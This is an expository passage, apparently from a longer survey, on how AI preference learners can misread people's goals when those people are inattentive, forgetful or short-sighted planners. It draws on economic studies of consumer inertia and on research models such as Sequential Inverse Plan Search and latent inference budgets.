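A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −K/d² + c/2, equals zero, which gives

d = √(2K/c)

If a review costs $20 and c is $0.10, the best interval is 20 months. Reviews and outdated plans then cost $1 a month each, whereas reviewing every month would cost just over $20 a month.

Because the interval depends on the square root of K, even a very small K produces a noticeable interval. If a review cost only 20 cents, a hundredth as much, the person would still wait two months, a tenth as long. Small departures from the best choice cost very little, so a plan can drift for some time before fixing it is worth even a trivial effort. Reis derived a formula of the same form for producers, as an approximation for small planning costs, with c replaced by the rate at which a firm following an old plan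 falls behind a fully informed one.

Reis calculated how long consumers would go between reviews of their plans, using published estimates of how much American incomes fluctuate. With one set of estimates, a planning cost of $30 leads people earning about $6,900 a quarter to go more than two years without a review. With another set, the same cost leads to a gap of only two and a half quarters, and a one-year gap requires a cost of about $80. The exact interval is uncertain, but all these intervals are long compared with the monthly or daily intervals at which a learner would collect records.

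Reis's formulas also imply that people review more often when their circumstances are more volatile, because old plans go wrong faster. He notes that a rival model by the economist Giuseppe Moscarini, which limits how much information people can absorb, can imply the opposite. A learner should therefore be wary of assuming that people check most often on whatever changes most.

Some people in the model never review their plans. They fix an amount to save and spend whatever is left, so their spending rises and falls with their income. They can have the same tastes as everyone else and differ only in how burdensome they find planning. If one of them spends every pay rise, a learner might infer that she cares little about the future.

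Reis links this group to the roughly one-third of Americans over 50 in a survey who had hardly thought about retirement, but his own numbers make the link doubtful. Under the income estimates behind the two-year figure, a person would give up planning her spending only if she would otherwise review it less than once in 41 years. His formula then implies a planning cost of well over $100,000, so something other than the effort of the calculations probably keeps most of these people from planning.

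### Fixed dates, random dates and triggers

In an earlier model, people review their choices at random times. In *Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices* (Mankiw and Reis, 2002), each firm has the same chance of updating its plans in any quarter, however long ago it last did so. Mankiw and Reis set the chance at 25%, so firms update once a year on average. They wanted to explain why inflation responds slowly to monetary policy, and they assumed this pattern of updating rather than deriving it from a cost.

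Reis later showed that if many producers choose their review dates independently, and their intervals vary, the share reviewing at any moment settles to a constant. A learner with data on thousands of customers could therefore assume a constant review rate, even if every customer followed their own schedule.

The distinction matters for a single customer. Suppose one person reviews her subscriptions exactly every 20 months, and another has a 5% chance of doing so each month, which also averages out to once every 20 months. A year after a known review, the first has certainly not reconsidered, while there is a 46% chance that the second has. The distinction also matters in macroeconomics. *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2015) reports that monetary shocks have large real effects in such models only if the time between observations is long,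 highly volatile or both.

Events can prompt a review too. In state-contingent models, people watch their circumstances constantly and act once the gain from changing is large enough. Each month that someone keeps a subscription therefore shows that she judged cancelling not worth the trouble, whereas in Reis's model a month between review dates reveals nothing new about what she wants.

A 1992 tax change gives some evidence that people do not constantly monitor their finances. President George H. W. Bush lowered the amount withheld from employees' pay by about $29 a month. Reis reports that the economists Matthew Shapiro and Joel Slemrod surveyed 501 people a month or two after the announcement. About half were unaware of any change, and as many as two-thirds did not know whether withholding had gone up or down.

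But people don't wait for their next scheduled review after losing a job or winning the lottery, so Reis extended the model to let extraordinary events trigger an immediate one. If such an event comes once every ten years on average, someone with a two-year plan will abandon it early about 18% of the time.

### Twelve months of a subscription

Suppose a learner must infer whether someone values a subscription she has kept for 12 months. When people review this subscription, those who value it keep it 90% of the time, and those who don't value it keep it 20% of the time, perhaps because cancelling is a nuisance.

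If the learner treats every month as a fresh choice, the odds that she values it grow by a factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2) each month. Over twelve months, they grow by a factor of 4.5¹², or about 69 million.

Now suppose people have only a 10% chance of reviewing the subscription in any month. Someone who values it keeps it through a given month with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and someone who does not keeps it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92. The chances of keeping it for all 12 months are then 89% and 37%, so the evidence favours "values it" by only 2.4 to 1. A learner that started at 50% should end up at 71%, whereas the first learner was almost certain.

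A cancellation is much stronger evidence. In the first month, someone who does not value the subscription cancels it with probability 0.1 × 0.8, and someone who does with probability 0.1 × 0.1. The chance of a review is the same in both cases, so the odds are 8 to 1 that she does not value it, just as if the learner had watched her review it. If the learner knows that she reviewed the subscription and kept it, that favours her valuing it by 4.5 to 1, as much as about 20 months without a cancellation. It would therefore help engineers to record when people looked at a subscription and left it alone, though opening the page does not prove that they thought about it.

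These figures assume that both kinds of people review equally often. The table shows the odds after 12 months if they do not.

| Monthly chance of review if she values it | Monthly chance of review if she does not | Odds that she values it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 69 million to 1 |
| 10% | 30% | 24 to 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.98 to 1 |

If wasted money prompts people to review their subscriptions, as in the second row, keeping one is fairly good evidence that they want it. But people may forget a service because they never use it. In the last row, a long-held subscription is very slightly more likely to belong to someone who does not want it.

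The same arithmetic applies to a privacy setting, or to an instruction that someone gave a digital assistant a year ago. The learner also has to estimate what the person knew when they last considered the choice. The woman on the slow road compared the two routes six years ago, during roadworks, so her drive this morning is evidence about how she weighed the roads as they were then.

Behaviour can change without a new review. In Reis's model, producers choose a path of prices for the whole period between reviews, which can include a Christmas sale or weekly specials. Similarly, a person who cancels a sports channel every May may have decided to do so years ago.

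### Shoppers with old prices in mind

Reis used his models to explain spending and inflation, not to recover what any individual wants. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study that problem for shoppers who miss price changes.

They begin with someone buying two goods. When the first good is $1 and the second is $2, she buys one of the first and two of the second. When the prices swap, she buys two of the first and one of the second. Both times she buys more of the expensive good and spends $5. If she had bought the two baskets in the opposite order, each would have cost $4, and she would have ended up with the same goods and $2 more.

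A learner that models her as knowing the current prices can only explain this as error or as a strange preference for whatever is expensive. Both purchases may make sense if she is relying on the previous period's prices.

The learner cannot see which prices she had in mind, so Lanier and colleagues assume that, over time, the prices she believes in follow the same distribution as the real ones. This holds if real prices fluctuate in a stable pattern and she always uses old ones. It also holds if, in each period, there is a fixed chance that she keeps her previous price beliefs instead of updating them.

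Their method ignores which basket the shopper bought at which prices, and re-pairs baskets with prices to minimise total spending. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, like matching bakeries to cafés to minimise delivery costs. The saving from the new pairing, $2 in the example, equals the least utility she could have wasted under any well-behaved utility function. The method selects a function that achieves this minimum. Lanier and colleagues prove that this function approaches the shopper's true utility function as purchases accumulate.

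This result is encouraging because the learner doesn't need to know when the shopper last checked the prices, but its conditions are demanding. If prices mostly rise, the prices she remembers will be too low on average, and the two distributions will no longer match. The model assumes that her tastes stay the same and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to her. It also needs many purchases at different prices, which a grocery account may contain but a subscription held for a year at one price does not.

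### Health plans that renew themselves

Health insurance is a good test because customers can usually change plans once a year and often keep the old one if they do nothing. Between 2015 and 2018, 82% of returning customers in California's public insurance marketplace chose the same plan as the year before, according to *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market*. From 2016, about 60% of households could let their plan renew automatically. Many of the 82% may still have liked their plan, so we cannot tell from this figure how many had stopped thinking about it.

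Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that made a major change to the insurance it offered employees. Such a change lets an economist compare the plans people pick when they have to think with the plans they keep when they don't. Handel also estimated how much employees disliked risk and how much medical care they were likely to need, since a cautious or unwell person may have good reason to keep an expensive plan.

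LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) describes a study of 8,000 employees that found substantial inertia in their choice of health plan. It puts the loss from failing to readjust at more than $2,000 a year. A learner that ignored inertia would have to infer that employees valued something about their old plans at roughly that amount.

Older Americans face a similar decision in Medicare Part D, the federal programme that subsidises private insurance for prescription drugs. They choose from about 50 plans and can switch each autumn without a fee. If they do nothing, the programme normally re-enrols them in their current plan. Their prescriptions change, and so do the plans' prices and lists of covered drugs, so last year's best plan may be a poor one now. Yet Heiss, McFadden and colleagues reported in the first working-paper version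 of *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* that only about 10% switch each year.

### Inattention, effort or taste

People may stay with a plan because they have not looked at the alternatives, because switching is too much trouble, or because they like the plan. Economists have often combined the first two reasons into a "switching cost", a fixed amount by which a new plan must beat the old one, but this can produce implausible estimates.

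Suppose another plan would save customers $300 a year, and 10% of them switch. Under the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1 per $100, a $300 advantage alone would lead 95% to switch. To explain the 10%, a learner has to assume a switching cost of about $520. But if only 20% of customers look at the alternatives and half of those switch, a cost of $300 is enough. Both explanations fit the 10% equally well, but if the saving rises to $1,000, the first predicts that 99% will switch and the second predicts at most 20%.

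The 2019 version by Heiss and colleagues separates the two with a model in which the customer chooses a plan only if she first pays attention. They estimated the model from administrative records of plan choices and prescriptions for 2007 to 2010. It relies on two assumptions about what can influence each stage.

A past event, such as notice of a premium increase, can prompt a customer to compare plans. Once she does, only next year's costs and benefits should affect her choice. A rival plan's price cut cannot start her search, because she would learn of it only if she were already searching. So if two groups could save the same amount by switching but one has had more reminders, a difference in their switching rates is evidence about attention. If two groups have had the same reminders but could save different amounts, a difference in their switching rates shows how attentive customers weigh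 money against effort.

Both assumptions can fail. A rival's advertisement may reach someone who was not looking, and a past event may change what a person wants. In 2006, Part D's standard plan had a coverage gap, in which patients paid the full cost of their drugs while their annual drug bill was between $2,250 and $5,100. A summary by USC Schaeffer, a health policy centre at the University of Southern California, lists hitting this gap among the events that triggered attention. But someone who has just hit the gap may also value coverage for it more than before, and the model would then count part of this change in taste as a change in attention.

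Heiss and colleagues concluded that inattention is an important source of inertia. Switching costs also matter, especially for people with less acuity, the paper's term for the ability and willingness to choose carefully. In their simulations, policies that made people pay attention did at least as much good as policies that made switching easier.

People were more likely to be attentive when their plan got worse or when they had visibly overspent the year before, paying more than the cheapest plan would have cost them for the same drugs. They were no more likely to be attentive after developing a chronic condition that needed expensive drugs, even though a different plan might then have suited them better. A system learning their preferences could therefore be misled by the reasonable assumption that a diagnosis prompts a fresh choice.

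The people who do switch are also unusual. Those who switched when they could have kept their plan overspent less than those who had to choose because they were new or had lost their old plan. A learner that relies on active choices because they are stronger evidence, as in the subscription example, will learn mostly about careful people. Active choices can also be poor. USC Schaeffer notes that nearly a third of consumers still chose plans with even higher overspending.

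Economists have a rival explanation for slow changes in spending, based on taste: people form habits and prefer to change gradually. For a learner, a habit of this kind is part of what the person wants, whereas inattention limits their ability to get what they want. Reis shows that the two theories predict nearly the same path for a country's total spending, so that path alone is not enough to tell them apart.

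He separates habit from inattention by comparing when each would make people slow to adjust their spending. Habit, as a fixed preference for gradual change, should slow their response at all times and to all news. Inattentive people should be slower in calmer periods, when an old plan does less harm, but should respond at once to news that nobody can miss. American spending adjusted more slowly after the economy became steadier in the mid-1980s. In 25 countries that ended bouts of high inflation with well-publicised reforms, spending responded immediately. Habit should also make each household's spending change gradually, but a study of American households found little sign of this. These findings favour inattention, although other things also changed in the 1980s, and reforms that end high inflation do much more than attract attention.

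A system that could distinguish people's preferences from their inertia might offer to move each person to the plan that suits them. Handel simulated policies that reduce inertia and found that individuals made better choices but adverse selection became substantially worse. Healthy employees have the most to gain from leaving a comprehensive plan. As they leave, those who remain cost more to insure, so the premium rises and more people leave. According to LSE's account, few people would then choose comprehensive coverage.

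Even a system that inferred every employee's preferences correctly could leave some of them worse off by acting on all its conclusions at once. Whether it should override a choice that someone has left in place is a separate question. The effect depends on the market. In Part D, Heiss and colleagues point out that inertia keeps inefficient plans in business and may eventually cost taxpayers more, because the government pays much of the cost.

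## Can goals be read from short-sighted or failed plans?

A person may pay careful attention to her options and still choose badly because she did not think far enough ahead. She may also make a sensible plan and abandon it halfway. A learner that treats every outcome as intended will wrongly infer that she wanted the result in both cases.

People seldom make this mistake about each other. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out that even 18-month-old children will help an adult whose plan has just failed in front of them. Researchers have tried to give AI systems the same ability by including the planning process and its limits in the system's model of the human.

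### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The bias they studied is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. A reward delayed by d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply value falls. If k is 1 per day, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

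A *naive* planner assumes that she will keep weighing her options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts that her weighing will change and takes that into account when planning.

In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Neither a preference for the café nor a preference for donuts explains this on its own, because if she preferred the café she would have kept going, and if she preferred donuts she would have gone to another branch closer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

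Suppose that a donut is worth 6, the café is worth 11 and k is 1 per minute. The closer donut shop is four minutes away, and the café is seven minutes away, with the other donut shop on the route at five minutes. When Alice sets off, the closer donut counts for 6/5, or 1.2, and the café for 11/8, or about 1.38, so she heads for the café. Four minutes later, a donut is one minute away and the café is three. The donut now counts for 3 and the café for 2.75, so she goes into the donut shop. Beth foresees this and takes a detour. If the detour gets her to the café in eight minutes, the café counts for 11/9, or about 1.22, which is still slightly more than the 1.2 for the closer donut shop.

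If a learner knows that a donut is worth 6 and k is 1, it can infer the café's value from Alice's route. The café must be worth more than 9.6, or she would have gone straight to the closer donut shop, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the second one. Her failed plan is therefore quite precise evidence that she prefers the café, even though she ate a donut.

In practice, the learner does not know k, whether Alice is naive, or how random her choices are. Evans and colleagues' algorithm considers many combinations of these unknowns with different preferences and beliefs. It calculates how likely each combination was to produce the observed walk, then applies Bayes' rule. Several explanations can remain plausible. If a noodle shop on Beth's route turns out to be closed, for example, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

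In another test, the learner saw the same person choose lunch three times. She went to the donut chain twice and to the café once, taking Beth's detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% also concluded that she prefers the café.

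Both figures are close to an even split. The paper gives the 54% a margin of error of 7 percentage points, though the margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would normally be about 14. Still, the judges clearly did more than count visits, since counting would have favoured donuts by two to one.

Their explanations are more informative. In one experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both Alice's route and Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without this evidence. They more often suggested a false belief or an ordinary preference, such as liking the second donut shop better, and the model also ranked these above temptation. This agreement shows that the model reasons somewhat like a person, but we can't check whether either is right, because Alice and Beth are figures on a grid with no real preferences.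 Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Hyperbolic discounting is a bias in how people weigh rewards. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, distinguishes such biases from *cognitive bounds*, which are limits of time and memory that also affect machines. The number of possible sequences of actions and outcomes rises steeply as a problem gets larger, so any person or machine with limited time will be unable to solve some problems exactly.

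In a 2015 workshop paper, summarised by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, Evans and Goodman modelled two kinds of planner who respond to this by looking only a short way ahead. A *reward-myopic* planner ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps. An *update-myopic* planner counts later rewards but ignores anything she might learn after a certain number of steps.

Suppose a visitor to a town will eat out on ten evenings. She knows restaurant A, which is worth 6 to her each evening. Restaurant B is new to her and is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. B's average of 5 is less than 6, so a planner who thinks only about tonight goes to A every evening. A planner who considers the whole visit tries B first. If it is good, she returns for the other nine evenings, and if it is bad, she spends them at A. Her expected total is 77, compared with 60 for going to A every evening.

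Suppose a learner sees ten dinners at A and assumes that the visitor planned perfectly. Never trying B is the best plan only if A is worth at least 9.1, so the learner overestimates A by more than half. The error would be much larger if B had a 5% chance of being worth 100 and was otherwise worth nothing. B's average would still be 5 and the visitor would still choose A, but the learner would conclude that A was worth at least 34. According to Kumar's summary, Evans and Goodman showed that such mistakes can become arbitrarily bad, even in simple everyday situations.

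A learner that knows the visitor plans one evening at a time infers only that A is worth at least 5 to her, which is vague but correct. Evans (2017) also used restaurant choices in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* to compare learners that assume perfect planning with learners that allow for short-sightedness. He reported that learners that allow for short-sightedness can recover the true preferences.

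An update-myopic visitor considers only what her next dinner will teach her, but she does count the later evenings on which she could use what she learned. She would therefore try B if one dinner were enough to judge it. If it takes two dinners to judge a restaurant, one dinner at B seems to her to have no value as an experiment, so she stays with A.

People also find out what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an AI system that watches someone do this. The person receives a reward after each action, but the system sees only the actions and must update its estimate of her preferences after each one. Her early choices may be experiments, so the system would be wrong to assume that they all show what she likes best.

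### Plans that run out

A reward-myopic planner, which ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon, is a poor model of how people make many short-sighted plans. Suppose someone in a maze wants a gem 30 steps away but can look only five steps ahead. No reward lies within five steps, so a reward-myopic planner would rate every direction equally and wander at random. People instead head for a spot that looks closer to the gem and plan again when they get there.

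Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a human model that works this way:

1. The person draws a random search budget, which is the number of positions she will consider before acting. With the settings in their main experiments, the average is 38.
2. She searches from where she stands, favouring positions with a low total of steps taken so far and estimated distance left to the goal. Some randomness in the search means that she can overlook a good route.
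3. When the budget runs out, she adopts the path to the last position she selected as her plan, even if it stops short of the goal.
4. She follows this plan without further thought until it ends or something unexpected happens. Then she draws a new budget and searches again from her new position.

Unlike Reis's consumer, who sets the date of her next review in advance, this person reviews her plan when it runs out.

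One of the tasks is a maze with three gems, locked doors and single-use keys. A person who wants the blue gem may use her only key on the nearest door, then find another locked door behind it and no way to get a second key. She can no longer reach the gem, but someone who wanted it and had a small search budget might well have done the same. The model can therefore treat the failure as evidence that she wanted the blue gem.

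The learner inverts this model with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It starts with a set of hypotheses, typically ten for each possible goal, each consisting of a goal and a plan. Whenever the person moves, the algorithm gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move and less to the others. If a hypothetical plan has run out, the algorithm extends it with the same limited search the person is assumed to use. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops the weak ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal, or revise a plan from the point where the person departed from it.

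SIPS saves a great deal of computing by extending a plan only when necessary. Many Bayesian learners first work out the best action in every situation for every possible goal, which is infeasible in a large problem.

The human model also affects how a learner interprets a step backwards. A Boltzmann-rational person makes random errors in acting, so a learner can treat a retraced step as one of those errors. In SIPS, the errors occur in planning, so a person who turns around has probably made a new plan. In one example, someone heads towards the yellow gem, then goes back for a key that she needs for the blue one. SIPS then favours blue as the goal, while a Boltzmann learner continues to favour yellow.

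The table shows how often each learner ranked the right goal first after seeing three-quarters of a route, and its average computing time per step. The ordinary Bayesian learner assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The version in the last column had an unfair advantage because it received the routes in advance and could focus its calculations on them.

| Task and number of possible goals | SIPS | Ordinary Bayesian learner | Bayesian learner given the routes |
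|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Cyberattacks on servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

SIPS easily beat the ordinary learner on three of the four tasks, mostly because the ordinary learner could not finish its calculations. The ordinary learner's accuracy was 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty, the same as guessing. On the taxi task, which is small enough to solve completely, the ordinary learner was faster and, by this stage, more accurate than SIPS. The learner given the routes in advance beat SIPS on all four tasks, which means that much of SIPS's advantage comes from efficient computing rather than a better account of human error.

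SIPS looks better early on, when an assistant could still help. After a quarter of the route, it beat even the learner with the unfair advantage on three of the four tasks. In the maze with the gems, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 44%.

These tests favour SIPS because its own human model generated the imperfect routes, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded routes from five people. After three-quarters of a route, SIPS identified the right goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks, which is encouraging for such a small pilot. However, its accuracy with the blocks fell from 87% to 43% when simulated people used a cruder estimate of how close they were to the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of such losses to how random the resulting behaviour was.

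In another pilot, eight people watched ten routes and judged the goal as each one unfolded. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the Bayesian learner that had the routes in advance.

SIPS infers a person's goal from a short list that the designer supplies. This is enough to work out which gem someone wants, but most preferences involve trade-offs, such as how much extra driving a person would accept for a better view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's possible goals are endless and many of the things people pursue are only steps towards something else.

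### Estimating how far someone searched

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, jointly estimate a person's planning budget and her rewards. Their opening problem is one the Boltzmann rule cannot solve. In a maze with a blue star and an orange star, someone goes to the orange one when it is easy to find. In a second maze, the orange star is just as close but the path to it is harder to work out, and she goes to the blue one.

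Reaching each star is worth the same in both mazes. A Boltzmann learner models choices as based on true values plus noise, so it predicts the same behaviour in both. But a person who can search only a few positions ahead will miss the orange star in the second maze, however much she wants it.

The learner does not know the budget, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(action) = sum over all budgets of P(budget) × P(action, given the rewards and that budget)

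It then looks for the rewards, and the distribution of budgets, that make the observed actions most probable. Simulating a separate search for every budget could be very slow, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which improve their answer step by step and can be stopped at any point. A search that looks 20 moves ahead first looks one move ahead, then two, and so on. The learner runs this search once and records the preferred action at each stage, so considering all 20 budgets takes no longer than considering the largest.

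Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in a maze with five exits. The people had the same rewards but could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed everyone looked 20 steps ahead.

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the method, because the simulated people followed exactly the model it assumes. The Boltzmann model was less accurate than random guessing, which would have been right about 25% of the time because there were four directions.

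The method recovered the simulated people's budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues suggest that its wrong predictions came entirely from errors in the rewards it inferred. This is discouraging for preference learning, because even with the right human model, it was easier to infer how far ahead people had looked than what they wanted.

They also used records of real people playing a language game. A speaker and a listener both see three coloured patches, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. If two patches are purplish, a thoughtful speaker may call the target "blue" after realising that "purple" would be ambiguous. The planning budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player will think.

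Across almost 47,000 rounds, this barely improved predictions of which patch the speaker meant. Fitting a separate budget distribution for each level of player skill gave 84.0% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. Fitting one for each level of difficulty gave 82.7%, compared with 83.5% for the Boltzmann version. A model with no reasoning about the other player was 83.3% accurate.

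In chess, they modelled players as running Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and refines its estimate of each. The budget was the number of positions a player examined. With budgets fitted by player rating, the model predicted 44.17% of moves correctly. An existing method, which adjusts how much players rely on their first instincts, predicted 43.77%, and a network trained only to imitate human moves predicted 42.06%.

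The estimated budgets were plausible, despite these small gains. The model estimated larger budgets for stronger chess players, games against stronger opponents and games with more time per move. In the language game, it estimated that the weakest players did no reasoning about their partners, while stronger players sometimes did. The simpler models predicted behaviour about as well without this information, but an assistant could use it to decide when to help. A chess player who wants to win but stops searching too soon needs a hint, whereas someone who is playing badly to let a child win should be left alone.

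The chess result provides little evidence about inferring such wishes, though. Jacob and colleagues assumed that all the players wanted to win, and used a single estimate of how good each position was. The experiment with real players therefore measured their limits while treating their goal as known.

### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

A person may also consider the distant future but see it less clearly. Gabaix and Laibson (2017) show in *Myopia and Discounting* that this can make a perfectly patient person look impatient.

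Suppose she wants to know how much she would enjoy something t months from now. She imagines it and gets an estimate that is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. She also knows how much such things usually vary in value. A sensible person does not take a vague estimate at face value, so she moves it towards what is typical. If the typical value is zero, then on average she acts as if a future reward were worth

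true value × 1/(1 + αt)

Here α is the variance of the noise added each month divided by the variance in how good such things really are. α is larger when the future is harder to imagine.

This is the same formula as for hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k. But k describes how much less a person cares about later rewards, whereas α describes how poorly she can foresee them. Gabaix and Laibson call the effect *as-if discounting*.

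Suppose α is 0.1 and she can have a reward worth 10 now or one worth 15 in ten months. On average, the later reward seems worth only 7.5 to her, so she tends to take the 10. If both rewards were 20 months further away, they would seem worth about 3.3 and 3.75, and she would usually choose the larger one. As the date approached, she would change her mind, like the woman with the $100 and the $110.

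Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the resulting mistake with a "confused social scientist" who observes many such choices and assumes that the person knows what each reward is worth. The scientist fits a standard model of noisy choice to estimate how much the person discounts the future. Gabaix and Laibson prove that this estimate will match the as-if discount function exactly, although the person does not discount anything. Because the wrong model fits the choices perfectly, more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

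A preference learner would make the same mistake. If an assistant inferred that rewards ten months away count for half as much to her, it would recommend the 10, even if its own excellent forecasts showed that the later reward was worth 15. She would have chosen the 15 herself if she could have forecast it as accurately. Copying her discounting therefore becomes harder to justify as the assistant's forecasts improve.

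Noise draws estimates of future value towards whatever is typical, so it can make a future reward look better or worse than it is. If trips to a city are usually worth 1, a trip worth only 0.5 looks better the further away it is. A learner that can model only impatience cannot represent this.

The two explanations do predict one difference in behaviour. Someone who knows she has a self-control problem may give something up to restrict her own future choices, whereas someone with poor foresight never will, because she expects to know more later and wants to keep her options open. Beth's detour therefore points to a self-control problem. Alice's walk could in principle come from either, although it is hard to believe that anyone would misjudge the pleasure of a donut so badly just seven minutes ahead.

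Outside the laboratory, people buy few products whose only purpose is to restrict their own future choices. Gabaix and Laibson see this as support for their account, but it would also be consistent with people being naive about their lack of self-control.

They cite other evidence that apparent patience depends on how easy the future is to foresee. In one experiment, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract on-screen task, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging. People's measured impatience in one area is only weakly related to their impatience in another, which would be strange if impatience were a single fixed taste. People also choose less patiently after drinking or when distracted, though a self-control problem would explain this just as well.

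The most persuasive example for a preference learner is a study that taught older workers how delaying retirement would increase their Social Security payments. The proportion still working the following year was four percentage points higher. Because the lesson gave them information without changing their tastes, at least some of the earlier retirements seem to have reflected poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson expect discounting to reflect both real impatience and poor foresight, in which case a learner would have to estimate how much each contributes.

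### What a person has forgotten

A good plan can also fail because the person forgets information it depended on. Someone looking for a lost phone may check several unlikely places because she no longer remembers where she last used it. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model such a person as choosing the best action given what she remembers, and try to infer how quickly she forgets.

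The test uses a T-shaped maze. A simulated person starts in the corridor and can look into a room at the bottom, which contains an object such as a ball. She must then walk to the end of the corridor and turn towards the matching object. At every step, each of her memories of seeing the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. If that chance is 40%, the memory of a single glimpse has about an 8% chance of lasting five steps.

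A person's behaviour depends on her rate of forgetting. With a perfect memory, she takes one look and goes straight to the right place. At a 40% forgetting rate, she stays longer to get several looks. At 70%, she sometimes sets off, forgets what she saw and goes back to check. If she forgets everything immediately, she guesses which way to turn without looking. A learner that ignored memory might conclude that the person with the 40% rate enjoys being in the room.

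The learner in this study considers several possible rates of forgetting and, for each rate, several versions of what the person might currently remember. After each action the person takes, it gives more weight to the combinations that made that action likely. By the 45th step, the average error in its estimate of the forgetting rate was 90% smaller than after the first. Rates of 40% and 60% were hard to tell apart at first because they often lead to the same actions.

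Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It could do nothing, remind the person of what she had seen for a small penalty, or tell her where to go for a larger one. It mostly left people with good memories alone. It often reminded moderately forgetful people just before the turn. It gave directions to those who forgot almost everything, since they would have forgotten a reminder before they could use it.

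This is a better form of help than taking over whenever someone makes a mistake, but the test conditions favoured the learner. All the users were simulated, and the learner knew the layout of the maze, the form of the memory model and the reward for finding the right object, so it only had to estimate one number. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

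Some evidence suggests that real people both forget and plan short-sightedly. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, much like the visitor choosing restaurants. The best account of their choices was that they gradually forgot old results and planned using a rule called Knowledge Gradient. This rule counts the long-term benefit of what the next choice will teach, but not of anything learned after that, so it is close to Evans and Goodman's update-myopic planner. The combination predicted people's individual choices better than several earlier models, including one based on optimal learning.

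## How badly does a learner err when it leaves these limits out?

Modelling limited attention, updating or planning takes work, and many engineers skip it and use the Boltzmann rule instead. This may do little harm if the learner only has to predict the next click, but a learner that acts on someone's behalf will use the inferred reward function in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

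### Three kinds of error

A mismatch between the learner's human model and how people in fact choose is called *misspecification*. In a 2017 essay on the subject, Steinhardt and Evans describe cases that illustrate three different errors:

- The learner reads a limit as a preference. Someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, and the learner concludes that she wanted a walk.
- The learner becomes too confident. Someone puts off writing a paper for six days, and the learner is almost certain that she doesn't care about it.
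- The learner predicts well but generalises badly. Someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, and the learner decides that she likes boring work.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated the second case. The writer has nine days to finish a paper, and the work lowers her utility by 1 on whichever day she does it. Finishing brings a reward that the learner must estimate, minus a tiny penalty for each day's delay, so a perfectly rational person would either start on the first day or never start. One learner assumed that she was rational apart from some random noise. It treated each day of waiting as more evidence that the reward was too small to justify the work. When she finished the paper on the last day, its estimate jumped back almost to its starting value, because the only remaining explanation was that she acted largely at random. An assistant relying on this learner on day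 eight might have advised her to drop the paper. A second learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

In the third case, the mistaken learner predicts correctly on 99 days out of 100. A learner that correctly identified the goal could predict every day correctly, but a small mistake about the plan, such as predicting a day off too early, would bring its accuracy below 99%. An engineer who picked the more accurate learner would then pick the wrong one. A shortcut to the goal would expose the error, because the chosen learner would predict that she would ignore it and carry on with the boring work.

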